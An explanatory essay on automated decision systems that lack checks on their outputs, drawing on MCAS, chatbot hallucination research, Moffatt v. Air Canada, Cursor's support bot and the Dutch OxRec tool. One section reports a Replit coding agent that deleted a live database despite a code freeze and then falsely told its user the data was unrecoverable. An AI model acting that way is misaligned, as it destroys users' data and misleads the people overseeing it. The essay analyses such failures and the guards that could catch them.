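# How automated decision systems fail when nothing checks their outputs

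## What counts as a check on an automated decision

An automated decision system is software whose output decides or strongly influences what happens to a person or organisation. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies to work out entitlements and debts, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and companies to answer customers. Some are a few lines of arithmetic, while others run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Organisations adopt them to save money and to treat similar cases the same way. In many of these systems, nothing tests whether the output is right before it reaches the person it affects.

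The output of an automated decision system usually takes one of three forms. A score is a number that represents a risk or a need, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A rule-based determination applies written conditions to a record to reach a result, such as that a claimant owes the state a certain sum. A chatbot answer is text that software generates. It works as a decision when it tells people what they may do or what a company owes them, and they act on it.

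Scores are hard to classify because the organisation that calculates them often leaves the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet future payments, and a bank then accepts or refuses the loan. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, held that the score itself can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German referring court's account of how lenders behave in practice. Canadian officials had a similar difficulty with their own rules. The *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* conceded that the line between recommending a decision and making one was unclear, and said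 the rules were meant to cover any automated system that influences the process. Both approaches give more weight to the output's effect on the decision than to who formally makes it, which seems right.

### From fault to failure

Dependability engineering, the branch of computing that studies when people can justifiably rely on a system, has standard terms for how systems go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, typically a defect such as a wrong line of code or a broken sensor. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service people receive departs from correct service. In Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns an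 error into a failure, and one system's failure can then cause a fault in the next.

Suppose a programmer types the wrong income limit into a housing benefit program. This fault has no effect as long as every applicant earns less than both the wrong limit and the right one. Then a woman applies whose income falls between the two, and the program records her as "not eligible". That record is an error, but it harms nobody until the failure, when the refusal goes out and she doesn't receive the rent money.

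Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never get that far. A later step may overwrite the wrong value, or the designers may have built in redundancy to stop it. A check stops the error between the wrong entry in the database and the letter. It does not repair anything, so the wrong limit is still in the code and the next applicant in that income band will trigger the error again.

Under the engineers' definitions, a system fails when it falls short of its purpose. The written specification may describe that purpose badly, so software can follow its specification exactly and still fail. The definitions also treat a system and the people who repair it as a larger system, and count their repairs among its defences. An agency could therefore fairly say that its appeals tribunal is part of the system and that the system does check itself. But the woman has already missed her rent by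 the time the tribunal sits, so for her the useful boundary of the system is the moment the decision takes effect.

### Three conditions for an internal check

An internal check, then, is a step that meets three conditions:

1. It covers each output, and not only a sample of them.
2. It runs before the output takes effect.
3. It can stop or change the output.

An unchecked system has one path from input to effect and no working internal check on that path. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence and measure it by how little one system does to tolerate another's failures. By that measure, an agency that runs an unchecked system trusts its software completely, even if nobody there decided to.

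Engineers have built internal checks for decades under the names "guard" and "monitor". *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why they matter more with machine learning. Engineers traditionally justify confidence in critical software by understanding it well enough to show that it behaves properly in all circumstances, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. They can instead test, while the system runs, whether the required properties hold in the circumstances that arise, and take remedial action when they do not. The paper's simplest example is an unmanned aircraft under AI control that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can verify that it does, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays, without either needing information about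 how the AI chose its route.

An automated decision about a person can be reviewed by the model that made it, by fixed rules, by a second model built separately, or by a human. For self-review, a developer might prompt a language model to criticise and revise its own draft. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a workflow of this sort that extracted data from materials science papers with a precision of around 90%. Fixed rules are the most similar to the airspace limit. For example, a lender's software might have to state what change in the applicant's income would have reversed a refusal, and a separate program could then reject any refusal whose stated reason breaks the lender's policy.

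All four depend on the information available to the reviewer. A guard that relies on the same faulty information as the main system has no basis for rejecting its decisions. If a self-driving car's perception software misses a pedestrian, a safety monitor that relies on that software will miss the pedestrian too. Similarly, a rule against racial bias in lending is hard to enforce at run time if the lender holds no data on race. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the guard might then need its own machine learning to infer race, but those inferences would also need checking.

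Checks also make mistakes, either by raising a false alarm or by missing an error. A check's coverage is the share of errors that it deals with. In an invented system that issues 100,000 decisions a year, 2% of them wrong, a check with 90% coverage cuts the wrong decisions that reach people from 2,000 to 200. If it also stops 5% of the correct decisions, it needlessly holds up 4,900 people. Adding a second system may help less than expected, because hard cases tend to defeat both systems at once (correlated errors). Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it naive to multiply failure rates and conclude that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million.

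External checks, such as audits, appeals, complaints and court cases, come from outside the system or after the event. An external check can find the wrong income limit and get somebody to correct it, which a guard that blocks one letter at a time cannot do. However, it comes too late to stop the earlier letters from reaching people.

### An audit, a word filter and an official who always agrees

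Some arrangements that organisations describe as checks fit the definition badly, and it helps to see where each one falls short.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into production, and to review it on a schedule afterwards. This kind of audit may lead a department to fix faults or drop a bad idea, but it fails the first condition because the assessors never look at the decision about any particular applicant. Testing before launch is also limited. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is roughly even odds that it will survive the same number again. They allow that statistical testing might give adequate confidence in systems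 such as loan or job screening, where a wrong output poses no immediate threat to life, if other safeguards back it up. An audit before launch is therefore still worth having as an early external check.

A filter that blocks rude words in a chatbot's replies reads every reply before the customer does and can stop any of them, so it meets all three conditions. But it lets through a polite reply with the wrong refund deadline, because it is an internal check only on offensive language, not on facts. Saying that a system "has a check" means little without saying which class of error the check covers.

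An official who may overrule a score but never does is a harder case, because on paper she satisfies every condition. The SCHUFA case involved people like her. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* recounts, the court noted that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, and it treated the score as an automated decision even though humans were present at the bank. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. But a record of no overrulings does not prove that the official is failing to scrutinize the scores, since a very good score would produce the same record. Cases where the score was wrong, whether they came to light on appeal or were planted by a tester, can show the difference. If she approved those too, she has the power to stop the output only on paper.

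### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation investigators have documented one missing check on flight software more thoroughly than almost any welfare agency has documented the missing checks on its own systems. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020) identified software called MCAS as a common factor in the crashes. MCAS was designed to push the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too steeply, so that the controls would feel to the pilot as the regulations require. To do this it needed the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft.

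The aircraft had two independent angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash, confirms that MCAS used only one of them. Two flight computers alternated between flights, and the active one read the sensor on its own side. On the accident flight, MCAS used the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it, and mechanics had installed it the day before.

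The miscalibration was a fault, the false angle in the flight computer was an error, and the nose-down command was the failure. MCAS issued that command repeatedly because the software reset each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, and it could act again five seconds later. The flight recorder shows the 21-degree gap between the sensors during the take-off roll, before MCAS had issued any command, so the information that could have stopped it was already on board. Boeing's later fix compares the two sensors and, according to the FAA, blocks MCAS from using a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees, a limit that the 21-degree gap would have exceeded immediately.

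Other safeguards existed, but each failed to meet one of the three conditions. An alert was meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a mistake in the display software, it worked only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional gauge, and Lion Air had not bought it. Even a working alert could only inform the crew, and its procedure required no action from them. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off any automatic nose-down trim. That was a real internal check, but Boeing disabled it while MCAS was active because MCAS had to be able to move the nose down while the pilot was pulling back.

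The only remaining check was the crew, who could stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches, but only once it had begun to move the tail. The crew that flew the same aircraft the previous day did so after 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, although their manuals did not mention MCAS.

That assumption seems the most instructive part of the KNKT account. Boeing rated an unintended activation as "Major", a middling severity grade, because it expected pilots to counter it, and at that grade the certification rules did not require a second sensor. Relying on the pilots as a later check had removed the reason for an earlier one. The single sensor was not the only problem, since *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, and maintenance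 and crew coordination were also criticized. Still, comparing two sensors' readings would have worked, and it would have taken little effort because the data were already available.

Decision systems are rarely as easy to check as MCAS. There is no second sensor to show whether a claimant committed fraud. And while an aircraft can keep flying without MCAS, withholding a benefit until someone is sure also causes harm.

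Without a working internal check, automated decision systems can fail in several ways. A chatbot can confabulate, stating an invented answer as fact, and a customer or another program may act on it. A calculation mistake in a risk score can go unnoticed for years because a wrong number looks like a right one. A benefit agency can treat its software's output as proof and leave the claimant to disprove it. A model can predict its target well even though the target is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. A second system can accept the same wrong output as the first, and people can mistake the agreement for confirmation. A human reviewer can approve a system's output without checking whether it is true.

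## Chatbots that invent answers and agents that act on them

A chatbot that confabulates gives a specific, fluent answer to a question it has no information about. Most researchers use the broader word "hallucination". *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) defines a hallucination as any false output, such as a wrong number, and a confabulation as something that sounds like a real policy and fills a gap in the system's knowledge.

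Customers usually cannot tell a confabulation from other wrong answers. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a refund deadline of 90 days when the true one is 30. The software may have retrieved last year's page, when the deadline was 90 days. It may have retrieved the current page but misread it, giving the deadline for lost baggage instead. Or it may have found no page and generated a number typical of refund deadlines. Only the last error is a confabulation, and each of the three needs a different remedy. Comparing the reply with its source page catches the misreading but not the outdated answer, which matches the old page. Blocking replies that have no source page stops many confabulations, though a model can still attach a real page to a claim it does not support.

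### How a language model answers without a basis

Language models are first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model until it assigns high probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of documents. To answer a question, the software picks a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. No step in this loop checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

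Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model had plenty of evidence that the answer should be a day and a month, but apparently none about which date was right.

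The paper, most of whose authors work at OpenAI, proves that pretraining leads to errors like this even if every training document is accurate. The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Half the examples in the judging task are valid answers and half are random errors, and the model accepts an answer if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers. With |V| as the number of valid answers, the result is:

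error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from those of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is right and 364 are wrong. Every date then gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and misclassifies half the examples. Here δ is zero, and the formula puts the error rate at 1 − 1/364 or higher, about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text poorly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

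Models are almost as unreliable on facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of this proof, finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about arithmetic or facts that appear more than once. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can also be more probable than the true one when documents seldom mention a fact or word it inconsistently. Customer service probably involves many questions that models are prone to get wrong, since a company's refund terms may be on a single web page and customers may ask about policies that don't exist.

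Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the tests developers use to measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing would score better than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

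A model's internal state often indicates that a question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small models on questions with and without answers. Just before each model produced its first word, they took the score of the highest-scoring word that could begin an answer and subtracted the score of the highest-scoring word that could begin a reply like "I don't know". A positive difference meant the model was leaning towards answering, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about whether a question could be answered. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

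Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Components in the earlier layers increase the model's preference for answering, and components in later layers reduce it, often by too little. Amplifying the later components as much as a thousandfold barely reduced the unsupported answers. A small separate program that used the activity of all these components chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did.

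*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that when a model was asked for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, its late layers mostly predicted "Nor", copying the made-up name. An internal signal perfectly separated fake names from real ones, but it also made words of refusal less likely. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* recounts a finding by Anthropic's researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, refuses by default and that "known entity" features suppress the refusal. If so, a familiar name could switch off the refusal even when the model has no facts to give. Most of this evidence comes from small models, so it is less certain that the largest current models work the same way.

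Relying on an instruction such as "say so if you don't know" is therefore risky. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues that such instructions will be unreliable when the model's self-assessment is part of the fault, and that a gate outside the model can catch some of those cases.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they lack the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test: 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, each with one short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The models get no documents or search tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect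 or not attempted. The firm's hallucination rate is then:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial one. Correct answers are not counted.

At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Google's lead is recent, since its Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the earlier version of the test, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*.

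The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5 questions in 100. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

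Caution has a price. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon answered 50% correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly with a rate of 51%. Out of 100 questions, then, Argon got about 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong, and Astra about 63 right and 19 wrong. The firm's overall index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the two models came out almost level, at 42 and 43. For a quiz that seems fair. For a company whose customers spend money on the strength of each reply, a wrong answer probably costs much more than a missing one, and Argon would be the better choice. (Argon's later drop from 15% to 4% coincided with a change in the question set, so it may not reflect a change in the model.)

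Other tests give very different numbers. OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Tests that give rates as far apart as 2% and 50% are almost certainly measuring different things. The Artificial Analysis rate also doesn't predict how often a support chatbot will be wrong, because companies usually give their chatbots documents to work from. It is a better guide to what may happen when those documents don't cover the customer's question.

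### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada's chatbot gave a well-known wrong answer about bereavement fares, described in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced bereavement rate. The chatbot said customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

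The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, within the 90 days. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused to pay.

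The airline argued to the tribunal that Moffatt could have found the correct information through the link. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the terms of its tariff protected it. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the argument about agents to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He dismissed the tariff argument because the airline had never produced the relevant terms.

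Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He found that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot, because Air Canada did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare.

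Rivers awarded C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because of two C$10 addition errors, both of which went against Moffatt. The two tickets listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36, and he made the other error in adding up what the outbound flight should have cost. Moffatt's own total for the tickets was right until Rivers changed it, which shows that external checks can also introduce errors.

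The tribunal's decision does not establish that AI invented the chatbot's answer, though many accounts treat it that way and PYMNTS calls the policy "fabricated". Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply by hand, or the policy may have changed after someone wrote the reply. The cause made no difference to Moffatt's claim, because the duty of care covers what the company tells customers, however it produces the words.

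Checking the reply against the airline's published policy would have caught this error whatever its cause, and the reply already linked to the right page. The check has to compare meaning, because a filter that only matched keywords would have found bereavement fares in both texts and passed the reply. Even a good comparison would have missed an error on the policy page itself, and it could not have settled a question that the page left open. For refunds, it is simpler to have the chatbot show the approved text word for word instead of writing its own.

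### Who is liable for a chatbot's statements

*Moffatt* has become the standard reference on company liability for chatbots, but it is a weak authority. On a mailing list for scholars of the law of obligations, Steve Hedley described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, and Kelvin Low wondered what the missing contract terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer. A better-prepared airline might have used those terms to mount a stronger defence. Business Law Today acknowledges that the ruling did not come from a court, but treats it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

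Lawyers who have considered the reasoning mostly expect it to last. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which already made people liable for automated tools they had programmed. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note that no reported case in South Africa had tested the question by October 2026. They still think the company that deploys the chatbot will probably be liable, because customers cannot be expected to tell "official" from "automated" information on the same platform.

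That seems fair, since the company chose the chatbot and could have tested it. But liability is a slow and weak check. Moffatt waited 15 months for less than the price of one of the tickets, and a customer who never learns that the answer was wrong has no reason to file a claim.

### MyCity and Cursor

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that it was advising them to break the law. The chatbot told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with limited exceptions.

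The chatbot answered the question about vouchers correctly at least once, but when ten of The Markup's staff each asked it the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A simple way to test a model's consistency is to ask several times and accept the most common answer, but here that would have confirmed the mistake.

It is unclear whether the chatbot invented these answers or misread its sources, because the city had built it to draw on the city's own web pages for businesses. Comparing each reply with the published rules would probably have stopped the advice about cash, where the law is short and plain. It would have been less reliable where an answer depends on several laws at once or on facts the user did not give, such as the size of a building. The city kept the chatbot online and responded mainly by strengthening its warnings that answers might be wrong. A warning appears alongside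 the bad advice and cannot stop it, so it isn't an internal check. It also leaves shopkeepers to check the law themselves, which the chatbot was supposed to spare them.

The evidence that a chatbot invented its answer is much stronger in the case of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In April 2025 some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support, and an AI system that signed its reply "Sam" said that a new security policy limited each subscription to one device. Users posted the reply online, and some announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that the company had "no such policy", blamed the support bot, and said that Cursor was investigating whether a recent change to login security had caused the problem.

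There was no published policy to check Sam's answer against, so a check would have worked only if the software treated a missing policy as a reason to stop the reply and pass the question to an employee. That rule would have blocked Sam's answer, but it would also delay correct answers about anything the company hasn't written down, which at a young software company is probably a lot. The rule would not have found the technical fault that was logging people out, though an employee reading the blocked email might have.

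Cursor's customers could at least ask the company whether the reply was true. When a model's output goes directly to another program, people may have no chance to check it.

### When the model can delete things

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that some of its output runs as commands. It might search files, change a program or send a payment, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. If it acts on an unsupported guess, it can alter the records that somebody would need to discover the mistake. Longer tasks are also more likely to include an error. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task would have about an 18% chance of at least one error. In practice, agents often notice and fix their mistakes, for instance when a test fails, but some actions cannot be undone.

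In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. According to his posts, it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he asked why, the agent produced an explanation that it had "panicked" after a query came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence, since the same model generated it and it may also be made up.

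The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. If he had believed the agent, the loss would have become permanent without the agent issuing another command.

Lemkin's code freeze was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent could still delete the database. Software between the agent and the database could have prevented unauthorized deletions by holding each one until Lemkin approved it. This internal check would not depend on working out what the model "knew".

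A check that asked for permission before deleting data would have missed other errors. Lemkin also complained that the agent had filled a database with thousands of invented people, which the check would have allowed because adding records is not deletion. It would also have missed the false claim that the data was unrecoverable, because that was a message and not a command. If the software had asked for permission too often, Lemkin might have begun approving requests without reading them.

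Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent confined to a development copy can make mistakes without affecting live data, and nobody has to judge each command. But finished work must eventually move to the live system, where a faulty change that passed its tests in the copy can still cause damage.

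## A reoffending score that was miscalculated for seven years

Jason Lemkin found out about the deleted database because his records were gone. A wrong risk score gives no such warning.

The Dutch probation service's main tool for predicting reoffending had both an implementation error and a bad model. An implementation error means that the program doesn't perform the calculation its designers specified. Testers can find one by inventing a person, working out the score by hand and comparing it with the program's output. A bad model predicts poorly even when the program performs the specified calculation, perhaps because the model rests on old data or on a different population. To find this problem, testers have to compare predictions with what people went on to do.

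### How OxRec produces a score

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2016. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018. Their officers must fill it in each time they advise prosecutors and judges about a suspect or convicted person, for example on whether the person needs treatment or should stay away from a certain place. They did so about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate.

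The officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on matters such as age, past violence, income and drug misuse. Each answer has a weight, and the software adds the weights up. For violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The Oxford researchers estimated these weights with Cox regression, a statistical method that relates people's characteristics to how soon an event happens. In its standard form, a Cox model turns the total into a probability as follows:

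probability of reoffending = 1 − B^exp(total)

B is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within the period. OxRec gives the probabilities of any reoffending and of violent reoffending within one year and within two years. The two-year probabilities also determine a risk category. For any reoffending, "medium" starts at 30% and "high" at 50%; for violent reoffending, they start at 10% and 30%.

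The software copies the percentages and categories into the officer's report, so they reach the courtroom. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that referred to an OxRec score, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. The score is one of several things the officer weighs, and the judge still decides the sentence.

### Three defects in the software

The Inspectorate examined the source code, its version history and the functional design, and found three defects that had been there since 2018.

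In the most serious error, the software swapped OxRec's formulas for detainees and non-detainees. As a result, it overestimated the risk for people who were not in detention and underestimated it for people who were.

The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as a non-detainee. By luck, this did no further damage, because the two groups' formulas were swapped. A man who had served four months, for example, was wrongly classed as a non-detainee but still got the correct formula for detainees.

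The general reoffending score used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of the published 0.571. Under the standard Cox formula, someone who misuses drugs and should score exactly 50% would get about 48%, which is enough to move them from "high" to "medium".

### Faults in the method

OxRec would have been a poor fit for the Dutch probation service even without the programming errors. Its weights were derived from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners who were in detention at some point between 2001 and 2009. In 2025, Dutch officers were applying them to prisoners, convicted people who had not gone to prison, and suspects who had not been convicted.

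Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked its developers to test it on Dutch records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012. The tool was poorly calibrated, heavily overestimating how many people would reoffend. The developers corrected this by scaling down everyone's prediction by a constant factor. That can correct the average, but it doesn't change how the scores rank people, and the ranking was also less accurate than in Sweden. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden, which the Inspectorate classes as "reasonable", and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which it classes as "limited".

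Changed definitions may explain part of the drop. Eleven of the 13 variables have a different meaning in the Dutch version. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. A Dutch volunteer therefore gets the employment weight that the researchers estimated from people with paid work.

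The original model also had two variables that the Dutch version lacks. One is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data had no information on it, so the software scores everyone as if they had no such illness, and officers cannot enter a diagnosis. OxRec therefore gives people with psychosis too low a score, even when the officer knows about their illness.

The other missing variable is migration background, which the probation service left out because using it would have broken the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination. That was a good reason, but oddly, everyone now receives 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. This makes some sense for estimating a population average, but it is always wrong for an individual, who either has a migration background or does not.

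The proper way to drop a variable is to estimate all the weights again without it, because the weights depend on one another. If drug misuse and psychosis often occur together, removing psychosis from the model changes the right weight for drug misuse. The Inspectorate notes that the service could have re-estimated the weights during the Dutch test, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

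These faults are in the method rather than the implementation. The software did what the people who adapted it intended, so checking the code against the Dutch specification would not have revealed them.

### What the simulation measured

To estimate how much difference the errors made, the Inspectorate created a dataset of every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It scored each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did, and compared the risk categories.

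| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations were in the wrong category. The press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) gave the share as "approximately a quarter", which is too high. The risk percentages were never exactly right. Three-quarters were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2. The largest errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending averaged about one point, because the two OxRec formulas that were swapped differ less for violent offences.

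These figures measure how far the software departed from the intended calculation. The simulation contains no information about who reoffended, so it can't show how often the predictions were wrong. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which is easy to misread as a rate of failed predictions. Even a perfectly programmed OxRec would make many wrong predictions. The figures cover the software defects and the two missing variables, but not the changed definitions or the age of the Swedish data.

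The simulation also doesn't measure how many people got the wrong category. It includes every possible mix of answers, however rare, while real cases cluster around a few common ones. The true number could be much higher or lower than the roughly 9,000 people a year you would get by taking 21% of 43,500.

Even the finding that most scores were too low may partly result from how the simulation works. The swap lowered scores for people who had spent six months or longer in detention, and three of OxRec's four possible answers for time in detention fall in that range. If the simulation counted each combination of answers equally, these people make up three-quarters of the dataset, the same as the share of scores that were too low. Probation officers also assess people who have never been in prison, and the swap raised their scores. If this group is a majority of the real caseload, overestimates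 may have been more common than underestimates.

The Inspectorate did not study whether the errors changed what officers advised, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice.

### Why nobody noticed

Because the formulas and weights were public, testing the program with one invented person's data could have exposed the swap. The Inspectorate concluded that the probation service had too few software tests to detect the errors. The Dutch validation could not have found them either, because it took place before the tool went into use and tested the formula, not the program officers would use.

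A later validation might well have found the errors. OxRec predicts reoffending within two years, so by about 2020 the service could have begun comparing its first predictions with actual reoffending. Suppose the software gave 10,000 detainees an average risk of 35% and the real figure was 40%. The service would have found 4,000 reoffenders instead of the expected 3,500, a gap far too large to be chance. It would have had to check detainees and non-detainees separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. But the service never repeated the validation. No one person or body was responsible for maintaining its algorithms, and knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations.

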